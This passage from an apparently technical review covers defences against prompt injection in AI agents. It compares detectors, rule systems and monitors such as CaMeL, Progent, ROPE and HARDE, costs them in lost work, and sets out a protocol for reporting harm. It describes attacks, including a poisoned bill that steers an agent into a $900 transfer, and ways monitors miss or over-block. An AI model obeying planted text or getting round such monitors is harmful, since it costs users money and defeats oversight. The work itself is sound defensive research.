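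Detection is also easier to add to an existing agent, because a classifier can scan tool outputs before they reach the model. CaMeL, by contrast, replaces the agent's usual loop with a planned program, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the output format of every tool because the planning model never sees an output. ROPE needs the platform to supply trustworthy information about where text came from. For DTap, Sankar and colleagues used reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. Progent is an exception among the system-level defences because it can run as a separate program between an unmodified agent and its tools, although in that mode it doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

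Operators may also want to know that someone is attacking them, and a blocked call is weak evidence of that. In six of DTap's application areas, LeanGuard blocked 24,461 calls in attacked runs and 15,291 in runs with no attack. Most of the blocked calls in runs with no attack were attempts to do ordinary work without the necessary permission. Less strict rules would block fewer of these, but agents would still make mistakes. If a detector correctly flags the bill, the operator knows where the planted text is and can remove the file, warn the supplier and find out which other agents have read it.

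The two kinds of defence work best together if they fail on different attacks. Yang's fixed rules and one of the model judges made nearly independent errors, but only against attacks that did not adapt to them. An attacker who knows an operator uses both could look for text that passes the detector and asks only for what the rules permit.

### Rules and a monitor in one system

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HARDE*, combine detection with control over the agent's actions. They argue that predefined rules alone are too inflexible to cover very different risks, and that most work on monitors leaves open what should happen after a detection. Their design has three parts:

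- A trigger examines each proposed action and lets it through, blocks it, or sends it for inspection.
- A monitor, which is a second language model, assesses the actions sent to it in the context of the task.
- A feedback step uses the assessment to correct the action or the agent's context, so that the agent can continue with the user's work.

In the poisoned bill example, the trigger might let the agent read the file but refer both transfers to the monitor. If the monitor recognised that the $900 payment came from the attacker's lines, the feedback step could tell the agent to make only the $100 payment.

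Another language model designs these parts by trial and error. It first tries changes to one part at a time and writes a guide to what helped. It then revises the system over up to ten rounds, scoring each version by the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed. The final test uses cases excluded from the tuning.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and the small model Qwen3-8B as the monitor, the share of AgentDyn runs in which the attack failed rose from 86.9% to 100%. On a part of Agent-SafetyBench in which misleading information comes from the environment, the corresponding share rose from 69.5% to 90.0%. But a plain monitor that checked every step also stopped all the AgentDyn attacks, so the AgentDyn result does not show that the trigger or the feedback step made the agent safer.

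HARDE has no guarantee like ROPE's, because its monitor is a language model that can make mistakes about the text it assesses. The test cases also came from the same benchmarks as the tuning cases, so the results are weak evidence of how well HARDE handles new kinds of attack. Performance fell when Liu and colleagues reused a guide written for one monitor model with another, which suggests that an operator who replaces the monitor should tune the system again.

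## What do defences cost in useful work?

An agent that never acts would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would also do no useful work. *AutoDojo* cites this outcome in Li and colleagues' AgentDyn results for CaMeL, the design that fixes the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. For every model they evaluated, no attack succeeded and the agent completed none of the users' tasks.

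Measuring only useful work is just as misleading, because an operator can see normal results while attacks succeed. In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents skills that contained hidden attacks. GPT-5.4 completed 45.3% of its tasks with the clean skills and 47.7% with the poisoned ones, yet 86.3% of the attacks that could act within a single task succeeded against it.

### Reading one score against the other

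A plot can show both scores, with attack success on the horizontal axis and benign utility on the vertical axis. The best position is the top left, where the agent does all its work and no attack succeeds. The idle agent is at the bottom left. A capable agent with no defence is near the top, and is further right the more vulnerable it is to attacks.

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures, tasks completed and attacks stopped, and better on at least one. If only these two measures matter, there is no reason to choose a dominated defence. The defences that no other defence dominates form the Pareto frontier. Moving along the frontier means completing fewer tasks to stop more attacks, or the reverse, so the choice depends on how much harm failed tasks and successful attacks do.

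Debenedetti and colleagues published an early comparison of this kind in 2024, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table gives figures from their appendix.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Detector that aborts the run | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| User's request repeated after each tool call | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
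| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

Other parts of the paper give slightly different numbers, 7.5% for attacks on the tool filter and 48% for attacks on the undefended agent, but they don't change the comparison.

The detector and the tool filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but the detector lowered the agent's benign utility by 27.5 points, which Debenedetti and colleagues attribute to false alarms. The tool filter did not lower it, so it is the better of the two. Repeating the user's request let more attacks through than the tool filter did, but the agent completed more tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that repeating the request would withstand attacks adapted to it.

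Two of the defences appear to have improved the agent's ordinary work, perhaps because they put more emphasis on the user's instructions. The tool filter's gain of four points could easily be chance, since the benchmark has only 97 user tasks. The gain of 16 points from repeating the user's request is less likely to be chance.

Aborting also lowers utility under attack. With the detector, the agent finished the user's task safely in only 21% of attacked runs, fewer than with no defence.

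### Ten defences on the same tasks

*AutoDojo* compares ten defences on 57 of AgentDojo's user tasks. The next table gives its results for two agents. The attack figure is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack or of attacks revised over six rounds, whichever is higher, because a real attacker could use either.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini: attacks succeeding | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks succeeding |
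|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 8.7% |
| Reminder not to obey tool outputs | 68.4% | 40.4% | 80.7% | 2.1% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 70.2% | 5.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% | 84.2% | 5.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 15.4% | 50.9% | 3.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 73.7% | 1.8% |
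| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini, Progent dominates all three classifiers (Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and ProtectAI), meaning that it does at least as well on both security and useful work, and better on at least one. ROPE dominates DRIFT in the same sense. No defence dominates CaMeL, because it alone stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 15 of the 57 tasks with it, compared with 38 when undefended.

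GPT-5.4-mini resists most attacks without a defence, so adding one helps less. A one-sentence reminder before each tool output reduced the attack success rate to 2.1% with no visible loss of useful work. With Progent, the rate was 1.8%, a difference of one or two attacks out of 389, and the agent completed four fewer tasks. A more persistent attacker might get past the reminder more often.

Each configuration ran only once, and a single task accounts for 1.75 percentage points, so gaps of a few points mean little. Four of the benchmark's six authors also designed ROPE, so an independent test of it would be useful.

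A useful comparison for any defence is an agent that refuses tasks at random, which reduces benign utility and attack success by the same proportion. PIGuard left GPT-5.4-mini with 61% of its original utility. Against an attacker who revises the text, it protected this agent about as well as refusing 39% of tasks at random would have. Attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with PIGuard, compared with 5.3% under random refusal. PIGuard did better than random refusal for GPT-4o-mini, and it stopped every standard attack on both agents.

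### How the cost varies

The same defence can reduce utility by very different amounts on different agents. *AutoDojo* highlights in its text that DRIFT reduced utility by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its full results also show losses of 26 points on GPT-5.4-mini and 30 on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, but a small gain on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Progent reduced utility by up to 7 points on four of the models and by about 10.5 on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. CaMeL caused the largest loss on four of the five models, between 30 and 51 points. On the fifth, GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL reduced utility by 25 points and PIGuard by 30.

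More capable agents also suffered these losses. DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed the most tasks when undefended, at 89.5%, and its completion rate fell the most under both CaMeL and PIGuard. An agent that can complete more tasks has more tasks that can fail when a filter deletes information it needs.

With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, using the PIGuard filter meant losing a lot of useful work mainly to stop one attack that rarely worked. Without a defence, the model completed 89.5% of clean tasks, and the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. With PIGuard, the standard attack never succeeded, but the model completed only 54.4% of clean tasks, a drop of 35 points. Revised attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

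The loss also depends on the type of work. In *AutoDojo*, the PIGuard classifier checks each sentence separately and deletes any it flags, and the agent continues with whatever is left. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the agent, the agent still completed all 16 banking tasks with the filter on. On the travel tasks, it completed 16 of 20 without the filter and 1 of 20 with it. An average over applications would understate the loss for somebody using an agent for travel tasks.

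Most of the defences did worse on the AgentDyn tasks, in which the agent has to change its plan as it reads. The table shows how many of the 60 tasks each agent completed with no attack present.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22 |
| PIGuard | 15 | 3 |
| ProtectAI | 1 | 1 |
| Progent | 4 | 1 |
| DRIFT | 11 | 11 |
| ROPE | 26 | 15 |

Progent reduced useful work only slightly on AgentDojo, but agents using it completed almost none of the less predictable tasks tested here. Even so, the standard attack succeeded 15.2% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. ROPE was safer and preserved more useful work with both agents. The AgentDojo results alone would have been a poor basis for choosing Progent for these tasks.

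### Guards that stop too much

A guard that monitors an agent's actions has the same problem as a filter on its inputs. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, used 32 AgentDojo tasks and 64 attacked runs to test several guards around a small security model built by Alias Robotics.

| Guard | Clean tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 32 | 16 of 64 |
| Fast guard, which scores its options without writing text | 13 of 32 | 4 of 64 |
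| Slow guard, which generates its verdict as text | 22 of 32 | 2 of 64 |

The slow guard did better than the fast one at both blocking attacks and letting the agent finish its tasks. The difference of two attacks could be chance, but the difference of nine tasks is less likely to be. A third guard, a fixed set of text patterns, blocked all 64 attacks, but with it the agent finished the user's task in only 18 attacked runs, down from 42. The test used only two attack texts, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the patterns would block attacks worded differently.

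In a separate test, Mayoral-Vilches put the fast guard in front of a general model, Qwen3.5-4B. Without the guard, the model extracted the requested facts from all 165 poisoned sources and never asked for an extra tool, so there was no harm to prevent, at least by this measure. The guard blocked 21 of the sources, which reduced the number of completed tasks to 144.

Ning and colleagues compared two language models as guardrails. At each step of an agent's run, the guardrail received the user's task, the skill files and everything the agent had done so far, and decided whether to block the next action. The first model missed only 4 to 12% of the successful attacks, but it blocked 40 to 42% of the other runs. The second missed 36 to 44% of the successful attacks and blocked 14 to 26% of the other runs. An operator choosing between them would have to accept either a lot of interrupted work or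 a lot of missed attacks.

An agent's own caution can also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest attack success rate of the eight configurations in *SkillHarm*, and explicitly refused the planted instructions more often than any other. Its task success also fell the most, from 61.4% with clean skills to 47.6% with poisoned ones. Ning and colleagues think that rejecting a suspicious skill may also stop the agent from using the legitimate parts the task requires.

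### What the utility score leaves out

Most utility scores count a task as either done or not done and ignore what happens after the run ends. In a workplace, someone then has to notice that the agent stopped, work out how far it got, and finish the job. This may take a minute if the agent explains the problem clearly. If the agent has already changed half the records, it may take longer than doing the whole task by hand, but the score is the same in both cases.

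A benchmark may also make the reverse error, counting a task as completed even though a person would have had to approve a step. Progent's main test, for example, used automatic approvals, which required no human time.

Checks also take time and money. In *AutoDojo*, both Progent and DRIFT call a second language model at every step. The two guards around the Alias Robotics model use a fast method and a slow one, which took about 12 and 200 milliseconds per item on another task, judging reported security flaws. At those speeds, checking 15 tool outputs one after another would take about 0.2 seconds or 3 seconds. A three-second delay hardly matters when an agent is paying a bill overnight, but it might when an agent is talking to a customer.

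CaMeL needs extensive policies for each application, which someone must write before the agent runs. *AutoDojo* did not test it on AgentDyn for this reason. Utility scores do not include the time spent writing these policies.

### When the answer loses something

A defence can also change the answer without stopping the task. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can avoid obeying a planted instruction either by treating it as ordinary text or by acting as though it were not there. If a user asks for a translation of product reviews and one of them contains an instruction, a faithful translation includes the instruction. A model that drops it has resisted the attack but left the translation incomplete. The result still reads well, so the user may not notice.

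A defence could also suppress harmless text. A bill might say "pay by bank transfer before 1 May", an instruction the user needs to know about. If a defence suppresses that line and the agent summarises the bill without it, the omission won't appear in an attack score.

To measure this, the researchers built a benchmark, SecFid, with 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting. In one, the model has to list every university mentioned in a document, and somebody has inserted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. Each way of handling the question leaves a different trace:

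- If the model obeys the inserted question, the answer contains "California".
- If it treats the question as part of the document, Stanford appears in the list.
- If it ignores the question, Stanford is missing.

Security is the share of examples in which the model does not obey. Fidelity is the share in which it keeps the inserted content that the task needs.

| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity |
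|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |

The published defences SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost identical on security, but DefensiveTokens far more often makes the model ignore inserted text instead of processing it as data. Hermon and colleagues examined the 574 examples in which the undefended 8B model obeyed the inserted text. With SecAlign, the model processed the text as data in 54% of them and ignored it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, the figures were 27% and 60%. The researchers tested 48 configurations, and none scored high on both security and processing the text as data.

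These are text tasks without tools, and many of the inserted instructions would be harmless even if the model obeyed them, so the security column does not estimate how often an agent would lose its user's money. The fidelity column is more useful because it measures damage that checking the final bank balance would miss.

The trade-off may not be permanent. The researchers trained a SecAlign model to prefer processing the text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. Fidelity on the editing tasks, which they left out of the training, rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while security stayed above 99%. This was a single training run, but it suggests that much of the text had been lost because of how the model learned to be safe.

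How much fidelity matters depends on the job. Hermon and colleagues note that a translation service might prefer to keep every sentence, while the operator of an agent that moves money might accept some missing text.

### Choosing between two defences

When neither of two defences dominates, an operator has to put a price on each kind of failure. Let q be the share of tasks that come under attack, U the benign utility, V the utility under attack and A the attack success rate. If a failed task costs F and a successful attack costs S, the expected cost per task is

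C = F × [(1 − q)(1 − U) + q(1 − V)] + S × q × A

This works with *AutoDojo*'s figures because its utility under attack counts every run that completes the user's task, even if the attack also succeeds. AgentDojo's stricter definition would count some of those runs as both a failed task and a successful attack.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Progent has a benign utility of 63.2%. Under the standard attack, its utility is 47.6% and the attack success rate is 8.2%. The corresponding figures for CaMeL are 26.3%, 24.2% and 0%. The table gives the total cost of 1,000 tasks, assuming that each failed task costs $5 because a person notices the failure and spends a few minutes doing the work by hand.

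| Tasks under attack | Loss per successful attack | Cost with Progent | Cost with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $2,660 | $3,690 |
| 1 in 100 | $900 | $2,590 | $3,690 |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $10,050 | $3,690 |
| 1 in 10 | $900 | $9,300 | $3,700 |

Progent is cheaper in the first two rows and CaMeL in the last two. When one task in a hundred is attacked, CaMeL causes about 368 more failed tasks than Progent, which cost $1,840, and prevents 0.82 more successful attacks. At that rate, CaMeL becomes cheaper once a successful attack costs more than about $2,240. If a successful attack costs $900, as in the poisoned bill example, CaMeL becomes cheaper once more than about one task in 40 is attacked.

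The cost of a failed task matters just as much. If an unpaid bill brings a late fee, so that the average failure costs $50 instead of $5, CaMeL is worth its extra failures only when a successful attack costs more than about $22,400.

With an idle agent, people would do all 1,000 tasks by hand at $5 each, for a total of $5,000. CaMeL costs less than that in every row, even though it completes only about a quarter of the tasks. Progent costs more than that in the last two rows.

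The inputs are rough. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in 389 cases, but a true success rate of nearly 0.8% could still produce that result by chance. That rate would add about $770 to CaMeL's cost in the third row, not enough to change the choice. Operators seldom know the share of tasks under attack, and in this example that share alone can change the answer. The utilities also have to be measured on work similar to the operator's. With Progent, the same agent completed only 4 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, so on that kind of work Progent would lose most of the advantage that makes it cheaper in the first two rows.

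## How should a test of harm prevention be designed and reported?

To compare two defences, an operator needs to know how often attacks succeed and how much work the agent finishes, with each defence and with none. A detection rate measures neither of these. The test therefore has to follow the agent from the planted text to any damage, and repeat the same tasks on the undefended agent.

### The protocol

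1. List the harms and every route to each of them. Money can leave a bill-paying agent's account through a transfer, a scheduled payment or a changed entry in the address book. The agent's answer is also a route, for example if it gives the wrong due date. AgentDojo gave the tool filter a perfect score because its check covered email but not calendar invitations.
2. Build an environment whose state a program can read, and test the checks before testing the agent. A tester can send the $900 by hand and confirm that the check reports a theft, then send only the $100 and confirm that it doesn't.
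3. Run each task clean and attacked, both with and without the defence, and confirm that the planted text reached the agent in every attacked run. The clean runs show what the defence costs in useful work, and the undefended attacked runs show how much harm there was to prevent.
4. Fix the defence's settings, then let the attacker adapt within a stated budget. Allow the attacker the same budget against the undefended agent.
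5. Record flags, blocks and side effects separately, with the time of each. Also record what the agent told the user, who often sees only the final answer.
6. Grade each side effect by severity, for example on the seven-level scale by Owiredu-Ashley.
7. Repeat the runs, because an agent may act differently on the same input.

Testers should list the harms before running the test, so that they can't later drop one that their defence failed to stop. The attacks also have to be strong enough to cause harm when the agent is undefended, or a useless defence will look effective.

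### Stating the attacker's budget

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had, what they learned from each one and what they knew about the defence. *AutoDojo* specifies all three. Its attacker sees only successes, on the reasoning that a thief can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a more generous test, in which an attacker trained on the same coding scenarios gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each attempt raises their risk of being caught.

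Operators face attackers who can make different numbers of attempts, so a report is more useful if it gives success rates for several numbers of attempts, such as one, ten and 100. Measuring these rates directly is better than calculating them from the single-attempt rate with the retry formula, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they rarely are.

When testers try 50 wordings and keep the one that scores best, its score will be partly due to luck. They should therefore test that wording again and report only the new results.

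### A scorecard with invented numbers

Suppose a company tests a bookkeeping agent on 50 user tasks and 20 attacker goals, which combine into 1,000 attacked cases. It also runs each task 20 times without an attack. When the detector flags a text in time, the system deletes it and the agent continues the task.

| | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
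| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Planted text reached the agent's tools | – | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detector raised a flag | – | 40 | – | 950 |
| Block took effect | – | 35 | – | 800 |
| User's task completed | 820 | 790 | 680 | 700 |
| Harm occurred | 0 | 0 | 300 | 120 |
| Harm reached somebody besides the user | 0 | 0 | 180 | 100 |

The detector flagged 95% of the attacks, but the number of runs that ended in harm fell by only 60%, from 300 to 120. Harm that reached another party, such as a payment or leaked data, fell by 44%. The defence also reduced the company's completed tasks by 30 per 1,000 clean runs.

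If a company published only its 95% detection rate, the figure would be true, but a customer might reasonably assume that the product prevents 95% of the damage.

### Finding the link that failed

The company can find the cause by sorting the 1,000 defended runs by what the detector and the block did, then looking up how the same cases ended without a defence.

| What happened in the defended run | Cases | Harmed without the defence | Harmed with it |
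|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Flag, but no block | 150 | 70 | 70 |
| Flag and block | 800 | 190 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 120 |

Of the 300 attacks that harmed the undefended agent, the detector flagged 260, or 87%. This is lower than 95% because the attacks it missed were unusually effective. But most of the remaining harm came from attacks it did flag. The system did not block 150 of the flagged attacks, and 70 of those caused harm. Suppose the timestamps show that the system scanned large attachments in the background, so the agent acted before the verdict arrived.

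The table also gives a rough estimate of what each repair would achieve:

- A perfect detector would flag the 40 harmful attacks it now misses. If the system stopped the same share of these as of the other flagged attacks (180 of 260), harm would fall from 120 runs to about 92.
- If the agent waited for every scan to finish, the 70 harmful attacks that now get a late flag would meet a block. If blocks worked as well on these as they do now (180 of 190), harm would fall to about 54.

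The company should fix the late scans first, although a team looking only at the detection rate would probably work on the 5% of attacks that went undetected. In the ten cases where a block took effect but harm still occurred, the records should show whether the agent found another tool or read a second copy of the text.

In a real test, an agent may do harm in one run of a case and not in the next. Running each case several times in both conditions gives an estimate of how likely harm is in each condition, and the same comparison can then be made with averages. If the records don't explain a failure, replaying the run from the point where the agent read the text can show whether the outcome was already settled by then.

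### What a result of zero means

A defence that lets no attacks through in a test may still let some through in use. If attacks succeed with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For AgentDojo's 629 cases, the limit would be 0.48%. At that rate, 10,000 poisoned bills would lead to about 48 thefts, or roughly $43,000 at $900 each. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent cases without a successful attack.

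AgentDojo's cases aren't independent, because they combine only 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals. If the agent would never agree to delete a file, every case with that goal will fail, and the tenth failure adds little to the first. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective number of cases:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per goal, about 23 in AgentDojo, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are among cases that share a goal. ρ is zero if those outcomes are no more alike than any others, and one if they are always the same.

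| Similarity of cases that share a goal (ρ) | Effective number of cases | Upper limit after zero successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 629 | 0.48% |
| 0.1 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 27 | 10.5% |

A test with no successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because every case ended the same way. The undefended runs give a rough guide, because they show how much success varies from goal to goal. The table also leaves out the effect of shared user tasks, which would raise the limits further.

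The same problem affects results above zero. In the invented scorecard, harm occurred in 12% of defended runs. The margin of error is 2 points if the 1,000 cases are treated as independent, but about 5 points with 50 cases per goal and a ρ of 0.1. A tester can avoid choosing ρ by resampling whole goals at random, recalculating the rate each time and reporting how much it varies, though with only 20 goals this method is also approximate.

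Repeating each of the 629 cases ten times, for a total of 6,290 runs, would give a better estimate of how often those particular attacks succeed. It would reveal little about goals or wordings outside the test, so adding new goals would help more than repeating the same cases.

A confidence limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related test of whether the model would attack nearby systems when it couldn't solve a hacking challenge. The model never did, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't show it would respect every boundary in real use, since the test covered only two planted services.

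### Why thousands of attacks can amount to a few

Attack tools can generate thousands of successful attacks that all use the same few techniques. Suppose 950 of a test's 1,000 attacks are rewordings of nine techniques and the other 50 use a tenth. A detector that recognises only the first nine will score 95%, but an attacker who uses the tenth will get past it every time.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by a team from universities in Canada, China and Sweden. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks neither had seen.

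| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks on which an attack worked | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Highest success rate of a new attack after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. The difference in the last row, 19 tasks versus 11 out of 40, could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates don't estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

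The researchers attribute at least part of the difference to repetition. A tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these compare wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, both collections added little that was new after an early point.

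The PIPETTE system sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept revising their attacks against the resulting agents for about 250 tries exploited at most 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of tasks without attacks, compared with 62% before, so it had not become safer by refusing work. PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the training, so this result doesn't show how much the variety of attacks contributed.

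A test set can have the same fault as the training data in the experiment. A report should give the number of distinct techniques and attacker goals as well as the number of attacks. It should also give the success rate for each technique, because the average over all attacks mostly reflects whichever technique the attack tool repeated most.

### How Anthropic reports injection results

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction in coding, other tool use, graphical computer use and web browsing. Anthropic has since released a newer model, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

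One test uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan took the attacks from its public contests, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that worked on many models. They cover 37 scenarios in which the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as data theft or an unintended payment.

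| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These models ran without safeguards against injection, but classifiers meant to prevent misuse in hacking and biology sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. Anthropic reports one successful attack in 1,653 runs by the older model and four in 5,471 by Fable 5.1. The single-attempt figure is based on these five successes. Even if all the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.16%.

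The other main test uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones. Anthropic reports results with and without its injection probes, which inspect tool outputs before the model acts on them. All models in this table had reasoning on.

| Model | Successful attempts: no probes → probes | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts: no probes → probes |
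|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% → 2.42% | 31 → 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 of 40 |

With Fable 5.1, the probes reduced successful attempts by 78%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by only 42%. The second figure better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If a 2.05% success rate applied equally to every attempt, nearly all the scenarios would have had a success within 200 attempts. Only 18 did, so the remaining successes are concentrated in certain scenarios, which developers can examine first.

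The two tests also rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark but much worse against Shade. If the card had reported only the benchmark, readers would have got the wrong impression of how the two models compare against a persistent attacker on coding tasks.

Results also vary by kind of work. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, none of 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one coding environment. With a graphical interface and extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

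This is close to the protocol in several respects, since Anthropic states the number of attempts and shows what its probes add. But the coding table has no columns for flags that failed to stop an attack or for user tasks completed with the probes on, so readers can't tell which step failed in the remaining 18 scenarios or how much the probes reduced useful work.

### How OpenAI reports them

According to OpenAI's September 2026 system card, GPT-6 Astra resisted indirect attacks by GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages measure how often attacks succeed in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. OpenAI released a newer version of the model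 in November, with its own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which made it highly resistant to them, and continued the approach with Astra. A high score against GPT-Red may therefore partly reflect this training, so an outside test is a useful check. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

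That figure cannot be compared directly with Fable 5.1's 1.0%, because the attack sets differ slightly and the companies used different safeguards. Anthropic also notes that models targeted in the contests usually do worse on the benchmark, because entrants tailored attacks to them.

OpenAI comes closer to reporting harm in a separate test of realistic office work. The tasks are hard because instructions are ambiguous, resources look alike and permissions are complicated. The card gives a rate for each kind of bad outcome, with and without a policy on when the model should ask the user for approval.

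| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol: no policy → policy | GPT-6 Astra: no policy → policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

For Sol, the policy prevented about 80% of unauthorised transactions but only 38% of data leaks. For Astra, it had no visible effect on leaks. These differences aren't visible in the overall rate, and an operator whose agent handles medical records would care much more about the leaks. Readers would learn more about harm from the same kind of table for planted attacks, with and without safeguards, than from a single resistance score.

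### Government institutes

In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published agent-hijacking tests based on AgentDojo, using an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, developed for that agent, succeeded 81% of the time. When the testers made 25 attempts at each task instead of one, average success rose from 57% to 80%. They recommended examining each attacker goal separately because the consequences differ.

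These tests measured how vulnerable an agent is without defenses, so they cover only part of the protocol. The Gray Swan benchmark, which both institutes helped to make, adds newer attacks and lets companies report results for several attempts. Requiring every developer to report results both with and without safeguards would make the benchmark more useful for comparing products. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra protection.

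### What detection scores are still good for

The report should include detection scores beside the harm results. In the invented scorecard, without the detector's flags, the company could not have seen that late scans were a bigger problem than missed attacks. Testing a detector without running an agent also takes little compute, so developers can check every new version against thousands of stored attacks and save full agent runs for the versions that pass.

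A score is useful for these purposes only if the report gives the threshold and the false-positive rate on the operator's own traffic, including harmless texts matched to the attacks. The report should also give the detection rate for attacks that harmed the undefended agent, which was 87% in the scorecard.

Flags can also help to estimate how often an agent comes under attack. In live use, nobody runs an undefended copy to see what would have happened. But if a detector flags a share f of all items, the share q that contain attacks is

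q = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. If a detector with rates of 95% and 2% flags 2.9% of incoming bills, about 1% of the bills contain attacks. The estimate is fragile when attacks are rare. If the false-positive rate is really 2.5%, the answer drops to 0.4%, and a new kind of attack that the detector misses would not show up at all.
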